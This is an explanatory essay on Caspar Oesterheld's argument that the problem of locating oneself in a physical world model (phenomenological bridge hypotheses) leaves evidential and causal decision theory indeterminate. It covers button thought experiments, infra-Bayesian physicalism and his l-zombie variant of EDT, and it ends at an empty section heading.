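# Caspar Oesterheld's argument that naturalized induction is a problem for evidential and causal decision theory

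## The problem of finding yourself in a model of the world

Naturalized induction is the problem of learning what the world is like when the learner is itself a physical part of that world. In a 2017 LessWrong forum post, Caspar Oesterheld argued that this problem matters for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions, as well as for the theory of knowledge. The two leading decision theories are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). To apply either one, an agent has to know which possible worlds it might be living in. It therefore has to look at the physical description of a world and decide whether some system in it is the agent. Such a system is called an instantiation of the agent. Oesterheld suspects that no objective fact settles which systems are instantiations. If he's right, both theories depend on a question that may have no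 answer.

Oesterheld's complaint is unusual because he favors EDT. He opens the post by rejecting a criticism often made of the theory, that it gives bad advice in certain medical examples. He is also fairly untroubled that EDT isn't updateless, meaning that an EDT agent doesn't choose the policy that looked best before it observed anything. He points out that such an agent would immediately rewrite itself to be updateless if it could. Replying to a commenter, he said that people on LessWrong seemed to have abandoned EDT mainly for reasons he didn't endorse, and that his own reason for looking beyond it was naturalized induction. He exempts logical decision theories from the problem. In those theories, you choose the output of your decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts it.

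### Evidential and causal decision theory

Under EDT, you should take the action that would be the best news, weighting each outcome by its probability given that you take that action. Under CDT, you should take the action with the best expected effects, ignoring what the action merely indicates. The difference doesn't matter for most everyday choices, but it does in Newcomb's problem, the standard example.

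Suppose you face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both. Given that you take only the opaque box, your expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that you take both, they are 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. So EDT recommends taking only the opaque box. CDT recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever it contains.

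The predictor can be much less accurate than that, since with these sums EDT favours one box at any accuracy above 50.05%. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, argue that problems like this are fairly common for that reason, since employers guess how trustworthy their staff are and parents guess what their children intend, usually with better than random success. They also cite a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one, so neither theory's verdict is obvious.

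Critics of EDT often cite the smoking lesion, a case in which a hidden condition causes both a liking for smoking and a disease. Everitt and colleagues retell it with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also has unpleasant side effects. Someone hands you a kitten. Petting it would be nice and can't give you the parasite. But people with the parasite pet kittens more often, so petting is evidence that you have it, and EDT seems to recommend not petting the kitten, which looks silly. One well-known defence is that you would already have noticed the urge to pet the kitten (the "tickle"), and once you know about the urge, petting is no further evidence of the parasite. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, lists this among several attempts to reconcile EDT with CDT, and notes that other philosophers have argued that the attempts fail. Oesterheld says in his post that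 such cases don't refute EDT, but he doesn't argue for this view. The problem he goes on to describe doesn't depend on whether EDT can be defended in the kitten case.

To see the fault it helps to have the two rules as formulas. Write m for a world model, which is a complete description of one way the physical world might be. Write o for everything the agent has observed (including what it has learned about itself), a for an action, and U(m) for how much the agent values world m. Then:

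EDT: choose the a that maximizes Σₘ P(m | o, a) · U(m)

CDT: choose the a that maximizes Σₘ P(m | o, do(a)) · U(m)

The notation do(a) comes from Judea Pearl's calculus of causation. It means setting the action from outside and cutting the links from whatever would normally have led to it, so that the action gives no evidence about its own causes. Everitt and colleagues show where this makes a difference by separating out a hidden state s that the action can't affect, such as the contents of the opaque box or the parasite. An EDT agent considering a gives the hidden state the probability P(s | a), while a CDT agent gives it P(s), and the rest of the calculation is the same.

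Oesterheld's problem is with o, the agent's observations, which the formulas for evidential and causal decision theory both condition on. Philosophers have spent decades on the difference between them, which is that the evidential formula uses a for the action and the causal formula uses do(a).

### Five possible worlds

The post illustrates this with an agent that considers five world models, each with a prior probability of 1/5. The models might be cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state by fixed local rules. The agent then observes o. Worlds m₁ and m₂ contain no agents, and m₃ contains no agent that observes o. Worlds m₄ and m₅ each contain exactly one agent that does. The first three worlds drop to probability 0, and Bayes' rule gives each of the other two (1/5) ÷ (1/5 + 1/5) = 1/2.

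Suppose there are two possible actions, and the agent takes a₁ in m₄ and a₂ in m₅. Then P(m₄ | o, a₁) = 1 and P(m₅ | o, a₂) = 1, because each action is compatible with only one of the remaining worlds. If the agent assigns utility 10 to m₄ and 4 to m₅, then a₁ has an expected utility of 10 and a₂ has an expected utility of 4. Oesterheld describes the EDT agent as taking a₁ to ensure that m₄ is the actual world.

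This is a strange thing to ensure, because nobody's action causes the starting state of the universe. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT amounts to an irrational policy of managing the news, and the five-world agent seems to be a clear example. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right about EDT but chose the wrong case to show it, since he relied on Newcomb's problem, where some rivals of EDT also take one box. Oesterheld does not dispute this part of the calculation.

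(CDT's verdict in the example is harder to read off. Under do(a) the action is no evidence about which world is actual, so m₄ and m₅ stay at 1/2 each. The agent would then have to know what would happen in m₅ if the agent there took a₁ instead, and the example doesn't supply that. The post only remarks that, for its purposes, CDT works in a similar way.)

Oesterheld's worry concerns the earlier step of sorting the five worlds into those that contain an agent observing o and those that don't. In the example, he stipulates the answer. But a cellular automaton is a list of cells, states and rules, and nothing on the list is labelled "agent", let alone "agent observing o". The probabilities of 0 and 1/2 therefore depend on a judgement about the physics that isn't part of the physics itself.

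Sometimes the judgement is easy. Oesterheld grants that a world of nothing but rocks contains no agents. The difficulty is to state a rule that works in general, and a mistake in the rule goes straight into the probabilities. Suppose that m₃ contains some odd, slow pattern of cells, and that a second rule, as reasonable as the first, counts the pattern as an agent observing o. Now three worlds survive with 1/3 each. If the pattern goes on to do something that counts as a₂, then taking a₂ no longer singles out m₅, and its score depends partly on the value of a world that the first rule had thrown away. Not one cell has changed. (Oesterheld's own demonstrations of how far this can swing a decision are two cases about buttons.)

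### Mental stuff and physics stuff

Oesterheld attributes the problem to a type mismatch, in the programmer's sense of comparing two things of different kinds. The observation o is "mental stuff", such as a number or a string of characters, while the world model m is "physics stuff", such as atoms. Checking whether o fits m requires translating one into the other.

Oesterheld takes the idea from Rob Bensinger, who had written about it on LessWrong. In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger describes the aim as a reasoner that treats itself, its data and its conclusions as reducible to the physical things it believes in. Such a reasoner needs rules that link an agent's observations and thoughts to particular physical things in a world model. Bensinger calls these rules phenomenological bridge hypotheses, or bridge hypotheses for short.

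His example is an imaginary agent, Cai, who experiences a sequence of colours: cyan, yellow, magenta. Cai wants to predict the next colour. It believes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid, that every tile is black, white or gray, and that its colours come in turn from the tiles to its south, west, north and east. On one hypothesis, the bridge from shades to colours is simple: black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and gray tiles look magenta. But the laws that move the shades around the grid are fairly complicated. Gray and white neighbours swap shades, except that a white tile between a white tile and a gray one turns black, and black tiles between white ones have their own exception and counter-exception. On a second hypothesis, the only law is that gray and white neighbours swap shades, but the bridge is more complicated because gray tiles to the north look cyan,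 as if they were black.

Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen so far, but they differ on what the grid looks like now and which colours will come next. So the agent has to weigh the physics and the bridge together instead of working out the physics first, and simplifying one tends to complicate the other. Bensinger illustrates this with two absurd extremes. If bridges may be as complicated as you like, the whole universe could be a single apricot, with a separate rule tying each of its atoms to some rich experience. If bridges must be extremely simple, you end up believing in a physical world made of objects shaped just like your own mental states.

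Cai's problem is easier than Oesterheld's in one respect. Cai starts out believing that it is the middle tile, and is uncertain about which shade of neighbouring tile produces which colour. Bensinger notes that Cai will also need bridges from its experiences to whatever hardware produces them, because a single tile is far too simple to do Cai's thinking. Oesterheld needs this second kind of bridge. The agent in the five-world example doesn't start with a belief about which part of the world it is, so it has to search each world for something that could be itself.

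Decision theorists did not run into this problem earlier partly because their models usually place the agent outside the world. The purest case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs that take in the agent's actions and print out observations and rewards. AIXI keeps the programs whose output matches what it has received so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Testing a hypothesis therefore only requires comparing two strings, and AIXI does not have to be located inside the program because the program doesn't contain it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such agents dualistic and compare them to someone playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. But an agent that can represent its surroundings only as a source of further observations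 cannot represent an anvil falling on its own hardware and ending those observations.

A model can place the agent inside its environment and still not raise the problem of finding it there. In Everitt and colleagues' model, a hidden state of the environment influences both what the agent does and what it perceives. But their causal graph has one node for the action and another for the percept, so whoever draws the graph must already have identified the agent. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about decision problems in general. To ask which agent would do best in a problem, you must already have divided the universe into an agent and an environment into which different agents could be inserted, and they think making that division is most of the work. A later formal theory by Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, attempts to make the division mathematically, with an operation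 that determines, roughly, which computations a physical universe runs.

### Which systems, and how many

Oesterheld deliberately sets aside the related problem of whether a world becomes more probable when it contains more systems that observe o. Suppose everyone agrees which systems observe o, and there are a thousand in m₄ and one in m₅. Is m₄ then a thousand times as probable as m₅, with probability 1000/1001, or are the two still equally probable, at 1/2 each? This question belongs to anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that you exist and observe what you do, and theories of self-locating belief answer it differently. It does not arise in the five-world example, because each surviving world contains exactly one suitable agent.

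An agent could solve either problem without solving the other. With a perfect theory of anthropics, it would know how to use the number of its instantiations in each world but not which things to count as instantiations, while with a perfect bridge it could count them and still not know whether the number matters. Bensinger lists finding reasonable prior probabilities for bridge hypotheses and taking account of the reasoner's own existence as separate parts of naturalized induction. Demski and Garrabrant instead list naturalized induction and anthropic reasoning as two separate entries.

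Demski and Garrabrant also brought Oesterheld's phrase to a wider audience. Their survey covers the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their own environment. They explain the difficulty of naturalized induction by his mismatch between mental stuff and physics stuff, crediting the 2017 post. They then sketch Bensinger's arrangement, in which the agent separately represents what it knows by introspection, what the universe might be like, and a bridge between the two. They aren't sure this is the right structure. They write that babies hardly seem to learn this way, and that each hypothesis describes a world as if from outside it, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel would call a view from nowhere.

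Demski and Garrabrant cite Oesterheld in their chapter on world models. They adopt his diagnosis of the problem but don't repeat his argument that it causes trouble for EDT and CDT. They come close to that argument in their chapter on decision theory, where they discuss two robots that run the same source code and have had the same experiences. One robot wonders whether its decision controls what both do, and Demski and Garrabrant observe that the answer may depend on where you draw the boundary around "yourself".

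## How a choice can depend on which systems count as you

Oesterheld's argument has three premises: EDT and CDT need a phenomenological bridge to recommend an action, their recommendations can depend on which bridge you use, and there is probably no objective fact about which bridge is right. If these premises are true, then in some situations there is no fact about what EDT or CDT recommends.

Both theories' formulas require a bridge. Kosoy and Appel argue that an agent like AIXI, which only has to predict its own observations, would still need one inside its hypotheses. The laws of physics don't include camera pixels, so the agent has to learn the laws together with a rule that translates quantum fields into its pixels, and the rule may well be longer than the laws.

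Leaving the translation to the agent also has odd effects. Kosoy described one to Filan (2022) in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP. Someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, and every pixel goes black. The agent now takes seriously the idea that ordinary physics holds only until all the pixels are black, and that a constant of nature then changes. "All pixels black" is a very simple event in a description of the world based on what the camera records, so including it adds almost no complexity to the hypothesis. A physicist would reject the idea at once, because the laws of physics don't mention that camera.

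An agent embedded in its world seems to need a bridge, though in ordinary life nobody notices. On every bridge that anyone would seriously propose, you are the person sitting in your chair, so the advice is the same. Oesterheld's two button cases are meant to show what happens when reasonable bridges differ on which systems count as you.

### One Button Per Agent

Two similar agents want the same things, and each is alone in a room with a button. Pressing agent 1's button adds 1 unit of utility, and pressing agent 2's subtracts 50. You know that agent 1 is an instantiation of you, and you have to decide whether to press the button.

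The post gives verdicts without sums, but the sums are short. Let p be your credence that you are agent 2. CDT counts only what your own press brings about, so it values pressing at:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−50) = 1 − 51p

Not pressing is worth 0, so CDT recommends pressing only if p is below 1/51, or just under 2%. If your bridge excludes agent 2, then p is 0 and pressing is worth 1. If your bridge includes her and you split your credence evenly, then p is 1/2 and pressing is worth −24.5.

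An EDT agent's choice depends less on the bridge. Suppose its bridge excludes agent 2, so it is sure of being agent 1. Pressing creates 1 unit, but it is also evidence about what the similar agent in the other room does. If pressing raises by c the probability that agent 2 presses, then pressing is worth 1 − 50c, which is negative once c is above 1/50. For agents who think very much alike, c is close to 1 and pressing is worth about −49. Including agent 2 in the bridge only adds another reason not to press. So when the correlation is strong, an EDT agent doesn't press with either bridge, and the bridge can change its choice only when c is below 1/50.

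Oesterheld remarks that this is essentially Newcomb's problem for someone who might be the predictor's simulation, where pressing corresponds to taking both boxes.

### One Button Per World

Oesterheld then moves agent 2 to another possible world so that the problem also affects EDT. Each of the two possible worlds contains one agent with a button. The button creates 1 unit in world 1 and −50 units in world 2. The agents are again similar and want the same things, and you know that the agent in world 1 is an instantiation of you.

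Suppose the two worlds are initially equally probable, and the agents are so alike that your pressing is no evidence about which world is actual. If the agent in world 2 counts as you, your observations fit both worlds and each keeps a probability of 1/2. The expected value of pressing is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−50) = −24.5, so you shouldn't press under either EDT or CDT. If the agent in world 2 doesn't count as you, that world contains nobody with your observations, so its probability drops to 0. The expected value of pressing is then +1, and you should press under both theories.

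In One Button Per Agent, agent 2's button is part of the actual world whoever you are, so the −50 stays in the sum. Correlation doesn't protect EDT in One Button Per World, because the −50 belongs to a world that the bridge has eliminated, and what a similar agent would do there no longer matters. A commenter asked whether Oesterheld meant only that you aren't in world 2, which might still exist. He replied that he meant world 2 doesn't exist. The agent believes that exactly one of the two worlds is actual, so if it is sure of being in world 1, it must conclude that there is no world 2.

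Saying that the agent in world 2 is partly you doesn't help much. Suppose you count her with a weight w between 0 and 1, so that world 2 is w times as probable as world 1. Pressing then has an expected value of (1 − 50w) / (1 + w), and you should press only if w is below 1/50. The calculation is the same if w is your credence that she is an instantiation of you. In both cases, you still have to judge whether w is below 1/50.

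The dependence of your choice on w is a problem for EDT and CDT only if nothing about the world determines the value of w. If the agent in world 2 really isn't you, then your observations rule out world 2, and you are right to press. Your choice then depends on a fact about the world, just as whether you should eat a mushroom depends on whether it is poisonous.

### Whether physics settles what a system computes

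Oesterheld suspects that statements of the form "this physical process implements that algorithm" can't be objectively true or false, because there seems to be no way to test them. But he says that people should probably think more about whether the problem is hopeless.

An agent can test some bridges, as Bensinger's Cai could by waiting for the next colours. But waiting doesn't settle which bridge is right in One Button Per World. Two bridges that differ only on whether the agent in world 2 is you make the same predictions about what you will see if you are in world 1. If world 2 is actual, one of them implies that you aren't there to see anything.

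An untestable statement can still be true, so the premise needs more support. Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states by fixed rules. For example, a rock might pass through four slightly different physical states, s₁ to s₄, as the sun warms it. If "A" means "s₁ or s₃" and "B" means "s₂ or s₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as an automaton that alternates between A and B would. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. He concluded that computation isn't intrinsic to physics and that observers assign it.

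David Chalmers replied that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did. To implement a program, a system must also be one that would have followed the program from other starting states and on other inputs, and nothing ensures that the warming rock would have. Chalmers found that this condition alone is too easy to meet, since a rock with a clock and a dial attached can satisfy it for any automaton that takes no input. He therefore also required the parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system. Brian Tomasik, whom Oesterheld cites on this question, is closer to Searle. He thinks that which mind a physical system amounts to is a matter of interpretation, and he gives contrived interpretations less weight than natural ones.

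Chalmers seems to have the stronger argument about rocks, which rules out the most far-fetched bridges. But the agent in world 2 is a thinking being who runs some program on any account, and the question is whether her program is close enough to yours. Chalmers's conditions determine which programs a system runs, but not which of those programs is you. She counts as you if you describe yourself coarsely, as something that presses buttons when it looks profitable, but a description down to the last neuron would exclude both her and you as you were yesterday. So Oesterheld's premise may survive for the cases he needs even if physical systems implement computations objectively. The better support for it is that nothing determines how finely to describe the agent.

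### Matching systems by their output

A more practical approach is to look at what a system produces instead of what it really computes. A physical process then implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. Oesterheld thinks this idea is on the right track but inadequate as a bridge, because two processes can have identical outputs yet very different "subjective experiences".

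His example is two ways of sorting a list. Given 4, 2, 3, 1, insertion sort takes each number in turn and moves it into order among the numbers before it, so the list becomes 2, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 1, then 1, 2, 3, 4. Merge sort splits the list in two, sorts the halves into 2, 4 and 1, 3, and then interleaves them. The two methods return the same answer for every list, so their outputs correlate perfectly, but they share hardly any steps.

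How much this matters depends on what you want the match for. A bridge has to say which systems have your observations, and if observations are something that goes on inside a system, then equal outputs don't show equal observations. If you only want to know what your choice is connected with, the inner steps don't matter. Two agents who always press or refrain together raise the same practical question however each of them reaches the decision. (Oesterheld later uses correlation in this second way, in a proposal that does without the bridge.)

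He adds that the dependence between two uncertain quantities is a table of joint probabilities, with no obvious way to reduce it to a single probability that the process implements the program. Requiring perfect correlation would give a yes-or-no answer, but it would exclude an agent who differs from you in one choice out of a million. It would also include things that match your output exactly but that nobody thinks are you, such as a lamp that lights whenever you press your button.

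### If there is no fact of the matter

One commenter thought Oesterheld's premise had implications he didn't want. If there is no objective fact about whether an algorithm exists somewhere, then there is no objective fact about whether any agents exist, and no decision theory can be objectively correct for them to follow. The commenter acknowledged that Oesterheld might accept this and say that decision theory is just something we want to do.

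He accepted some of it. He replied that the bridge problem seems to imply a degree of relativism about decision theory, but that decision theories may never have been objectively correct in the first place. A probability is right relative to a prior, a theorem is true relative to axioms, and an action is justified relative to goals. Priors, axioms and goals are not justified by anything further, and perhaps decision theories aren't either.

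The commenter answered that a starting point can be correct because it fits reality, even when nobody can prove it. The commenter's example was the axiom that a statement can't be both true and false in the same way. Any argument for the axiom already relies on it, but the axiom may still fit reality.

This is a good reply, and it also counts against the reasoning behind the original premise. Oesterheld argued that because we can't test whether a process implements a particular algorithm, there is probably no fact about whether it does. That is like arguing that an axiom isn't objectively correct because we can't prove it. The commenter was less convincing about goals. They proposed continued existence as an objective goal because whatever exists tends to exist, but this is also true of a stone, which has no goals.

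Relativism is also a bigger problem for EDT and CDT than Oesterheld's comparison with priors suggests. Someone who adopts a decision theory as a basic commitment can still expect it to recommend a choice. If the bridge is arbitrary too, someone committed to EDT, with a definite prior and definite goals, still has no answer in One Button Per World until they also pick a bridge.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

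Kosoy and Appel think the bridge question has a mathematical answer. In their theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis describes the universe from outside, covering both what the physical world is like and what every program in some large set would output. The agent's beliefs about the two are usually entangled. For example, if you run a calculation on your computer, you may not know the result or the number that will appear on the screen, but you know that they will be the same.

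In the theory, this entanglement determines what a universe computes. Kosoy explained it to Filan roughly as follows. You compare how the physical world would look if a program output 0 with how it would look if the program output 1. If the world would look the same, you have no grounds for saying that the universe runs the program. If the two pictures have nothing in common, the universe certainly runs it. There are also cases in between. If a screen shows the program's true output 90% of the time and the wrong digit 10%, the two probability distributions overlap by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the probability that the program isn't running is at most 20%.

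The agent finds itself by looking for its own source code, a program that takes in a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent imagines its program receiving "red room" as input and returning "lift the left hand", then returning "lift the right hand" instead. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the universe is running the agent on that input, and the hypothesis predicts a red room. The agent can use the same test to identify worlds it isn't in and can therefore ignore.

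This resembles matching by output, and it goes against Oesterheld's intuition about sorting. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, gives the example of 7 × 9. A universe computes it if someone works it out in their head, if someone types it into a calculator, or if 63 objects ever stand in a seven-by-nine grid. How the answer comes about doesn't matter. An agent who knows that merge sort and insertion sort always agree would presumably say that a universe running one is running both.

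The number of instantiations also has no meaning in this theory. The universe either runs you on a given history or it doesn't, possibly with some probability in between. To show why counting copies is hard, Kosoy asked Filan to picture two servers running the same AI in different rooms, then side by side, and then a single machine that computes every byte twice in case of errors. It is hard to say where two copies become one.

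EDT and CDT can't use this bridge unchanged. Their formulas use ordinary probabilities, and in a comment on Kosoy and Appel's post, Kosoy explained that with ordinary probabilities the test counts almost every program as always running. The test works only if the agent is so uncertain about its program's output that it doesn't even have a probability for each answer. Infra-Bayesian agents represent this uncertainty with a set of probability distributions and choose the action whose worst expected result over the set is best. Ogren says that these agents follow functional decision theory, one of the logical decision theories that Oesterheld had already exempted. Using CDT would make the theory considerably more complicated, since it would have to define time or causes.

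The test in the 2021 version could establish that a universe runs a program but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the physics might always reveal more computation. The agent's preferences therefore had to obey a "monotonicity principle", on which running more computations can never make things worse. Suppose an agent cares only about its own experience and could see a red room, a green room, both or neither. It must rank seeing neither as the worst outcome and seeing both as the best, even if it hates green rooms. Such an agent must also rank death as the worst thing that can happen to it, and can never count an extra world full of misery as a net loss. People don't have preferences like that. In a later review, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory, but still considered the theory the best guess available about naturalized induction.

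Ogren removes the restriction by changing the test. Roughly, the new version keeps only the possibilities in which the universe computes no more than the physics requires, so it can be used to rule out that a program is running. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021 but were wary of it, because the result could change when the same world was described in more detail. For example, a description in terms of tables and chairs might imply that the universe isn't running you, while one in terms of atoms might imply that it is. They expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.

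Neither version clearly supplies the objective fact that Oesterheld thought was missing. Suppose that the agent in world 2 runs a program slightly different from yours. Whether you are in world 2 then depends on what you believe about the two programs. If their outputs always match under your hypothesis, changing your output changes world 2, so you are there. If the outputs are unrelated, changing yours makes no difference to world 2, so you aren't there.

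Kosoy and Appel raise this worry themselves. In their theory, whenever a hypothesis includes some fact about a computation, that fact counts as physically present in the universe, yet the hypothesis seems to be only one agent's opinion. They tentatively answer that the agent is part of the universe too, so once it has learned the hypothesis, the fact is physically recorded in the agent, and anyone who knows that the agent reasons correctly has to agree. They suggest trying to prove theorems about when such agents must agree, and list this among the problems they don't yet know how to approach.

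## Reasoning as if you stood outside every world

If no fact settles which systems are you, you could try to make decisions without answering that question. In Oesterheld's version, you treat yourself as present in every world model, so you never have to search any of them for an instantiation of yourself. He builds this on an idea that Benja Fallenstein introduced on LessWrong in 2014 for a different purpose.

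### Minds that nobody runs

In philosophy, a p-zombie is a human body that does everything a conscious person does without being conscious. Fallenstein's l-zombie, or logical zombie, is a program that would compute a particular person's thoughts if anybody ran it, but nobody does. It exists only in the sense that a huge number nobody has written down exists. Fallenstein doubted that there are any l-zombies, since the universe is probably large enough to contain every possible human brain. But she wanted to know what you could conclude from your own existence in a smaller universe, where most possible people are never run.

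The difficulty is that an l-zombie's program would also conclude that it exists. Fallenstein answered that you may draw the conclusion anyway. If everybody does, the l-zombies are wrong, but nobody experiences the mistaken thought. The l-zombies' later actions mostly don't matter either, because they never happen.

Your choice in one possible world can matter in another if somebody predicts it. Suppose Omega, a trustworthy and extremely accurate predictor, tosses a coin with a 1/1000 chance of heads and tells you that it landed heads. You must choose whether Omega creates a benevolent superhuman AI or destroys humanity. Before the toss, Omega predicted what you would choose after heads. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have created the AI if it predicted that you would choose destruction, and destroyed humanity if it predicted that you would choose the AI.

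Committing before the toss to choose destruction saves humanity with probability 999/1000, while committing to choose the AI saves it with probability 1/1000. Once you know the coin landed heads, though, choosing destruction looks terrible. If the coin actually landed tails, the version of you who hears "heads" is an l-zombie, and humanity's survival depends on what that l-zombie would choose. Fallenstein concluded that you should choose destruction and be deeply sad about it, since anyone who actually experiences the choice is in the world where the coin landed heads.

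In 2010 she thought the only reason to choose destruction was that you would have wanted to commit to it in advance. She then considered a version in which Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned the star Alpha Centauri purple after tails. You have always known that it isn't purple, so you never had a reason to make the commitment. By 2014 she thought you should probably choose destruction even in this version, because your mind exists as a mathematical object whichever way the coin fell.

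### Adding an agent to every world

Oesterheld calls his theory LZEDT, the l-zombie variant of EDT. You add an extra agent, the l-zombie, to every world model. It makes your decision but has no physical connection to anything else. You then reason as if you were certain to be the l-zombie. Because the l-zombie has your observations in every world, even one containing only rocks, you can't use your observations to rule out a world on the grounds that you aren't in it.

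Write Z for what the l-zombie does after observing o. In the notation used earlier for EDT, the rule is roughly:

LZEDT: choose the a that maximizes Σₘ P(m | Z = a) · U(m)

The l-zombie can't push a button or pick up a box. Its choice matters only as evidence about what physical systems do.

In the example with five worlds, each world has a prior probability of 1/5. The agent in m₄ takes a₁ and that world is worth 10, while the agent in m₅ takes a₂ and that world is worth 4. Suppose that both agents always do what the l-zombie does, and that in the other three worlds the l-zombie is equally likely to take either action. If the l-zombie takes a₁, the probability of m₅ drops to 0, that of m₄ rises to 2/5, and those of the other three stay at 1/5. If it takes a₂, m₄ drops to 0 and m₅ rises to 2/5 instead. So m₄ contributes 2/5 × 10 = 4 to the score of a₁, m₅ contributes 2/5 × 4 = 1.6 to the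 score of a₂, and the other three worlds contribute the same amount to both. LZEDT therefore recommends a₁, as EDT did, but without first having to discard the worlds that don't contain you.

Oesterheld says LZEDT may give a high probability to worlds without agents but doesn't optimize for them, because it can't significantly influence them. In this example, that depends on the even odds. If the l-zombie were likely to take a₁ from the start, a₂ would be evidence for m₅ and against the worlds without agents, so the value of those worlds could affect the choice.

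Oesterheld treats l-zombies as a useful fiction. He doesn't claim that they exist, that you might be one, or that non-actual worlds deserve moral concern. Fallenstein, by contrast, assumed for the sake of her argument that programs exist as mathematical objects whether or not anyone runs them. Since Oesterheld can't defend LZEDT by saying that you might be an l-zombie, he has to defend it by what it recommends.

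### What LZEDT recommends

In One Button Per Agent, where both rooms are in the same world, LZEDT doesn't press the button, because the l-zombie refraining is evidence that both agents refrain.

LZEDT also pays in counterfactual mugging, a standard puzzle. Fallenstein's coin case is a version of it. Omega tosses a fair coin. After tails it asks you for $100, and after heads it gives you $10,000 if it predicted that you would have paid after tails. An EDT agent who has seen tails refuses, because it could receive the $10,000 only in a world it has ruled out. The l-zombie sees tails in both worlds, so under LZEDT the expected value of paying is ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

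LZEDT doesn't need a separate theory of anthropics. If a thousand systems in a world all press when the l-zombie presses, every press counts towards the world's value, but the number of systems doesn't make the world more probable. Oesterheld likens this to EDT combined with the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were randomly chosen from the observers in the actual world.

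In One Button Per World, where the second button is in a different possible world, Oesterheld says that LZEDT never presses, even if world 2 very obviously contains no implementation of LZEDT. This is too strong. He doesn't give a calculation, so the one here is not his. Suppose that the two worlds stay equally probable whatever the l-zombie does. Let c₁ be how much the l-zombie's pressing raises the probability that the button in world 1 goes down, if world 1 is actual, and let c₂ be the same for world 2. Pressing is then worth:

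½ × c₁ × 1 + ½ × c₂ × (−50) = 0.5c₁ − 25c₂

The value of pressing is negative only if c₂ is greater than c₁/50. If the agent in world 1 always does what the l-zombie does, c₂ must be above 0.02. The two agents in the puzzle are similar, so c₂ is presumably far above that, and Oesterheld is right about the case as he describes it. The agent in world 2 could even follow some other decision theory and still agree with you often enough. But if a coin toss determines whether the button in world 2 is pressed, c₂ is 0, pressing is worth 0.5, and LZEDT presses even though world 2 might be actual.

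LZEDT uses the same 1/50 threshold as ordinary EDT but applies it to the ratio c₂/c₁ instead of the weight w. The same test applies in One Button Per Agent, since pressing there is worth c₁ − 50c₂.

Oesterheld was less sure about Coin Flip Creation, a problem devised by Johannes Treutlein, with whom he had developed most of his views on the subject. Omega tells you that it tossed a coin before creating you. If the coin landed heads, Omega put $1 million in the opaque box and made you someone who would take only that box in this situation. If it landed tails, Omega left the opaque box empty and made you someone who would take both boxes. EDT takes one box, because doing so is evidence that the coin landed heads. CDT takes both, and Treutlein expected most logical decision theories to do the same, because the coin doesn't implement anyone's decision procedure.

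Oesterheld thinks EDT seems to get this right, but says it is unclear what LZEDT would do. One likely reason is that EDT relies on your being the person in front of the boxes. If you take one box and Omega made you, the coin landed heads. The l-zombie can't reason like this, because it might take one box in a world where the coin landed tails and Omega made somebody else, who takes both.

### Not updating on your own existence

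An EDT agent would rewrite itself to be updateless if it could. But by then it already knows that it exists, so it can assume this when choosing its new policy. An LZEDT agent doesn't assume even its own existence, and Oesterheld thinks this is often counterintuitive.

A case by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, quoted in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, shows why. You are deciding whether to have a child, which you know would make your life miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory (FDT), as you do. If FDT advised against having children, you might well not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT seems to tell you to have the child, even though you already exist. LZEDT would reason similarly, provided that your father's choice correlates with the l-zombie's.

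Some people accept such verdicts. *The omnizoid Heighn FDT debate 5* considers a predictor who creates only people who will cut off their own legs once they exist. The post argues that you should cut off your legs, because your decision procedure also makes that choice inside the predictor's head before you exist. This defence doesn't apply to One Button Per World, which has no predictor.

Oesterheld thinks that even ordinary updatelessness is best justified by precommitment. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) similarly recommends making a single "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier, and argues that someone who does so will act just as FDT recommends. This is a natural defence of paying in counterfactual mugging, but a weaker defence of LZEDT, because nobody can commit to anything before they exist, and someone who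 already exists has little reason to make sacrifices for worlds they know aren't actual. Fallenstein's purple star raises the same difficulty. She could answer that your mind is a mathematical object in both worlds, but Oesterheld can't say this if the l-zombie is only a fiction.

He was undecided about LZEDT. He liked that it avoids the bridge, handles anthropics without extra rules and is updateless without having to rewrite itself. But he suggested that it might be a very wrong bridge, one that links your algorithm to fictions instead of to your real instantiations. He wrote that it might be more reasonable to keep ordinary EDT and count anything that could potentially be you as you. Such an agent would still consider world 2 in One Button Per World and could ignore the world of rocks, but it would need a way to tell what could potentially be itself.

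### Updateless decision theory and the five-and-ten problem

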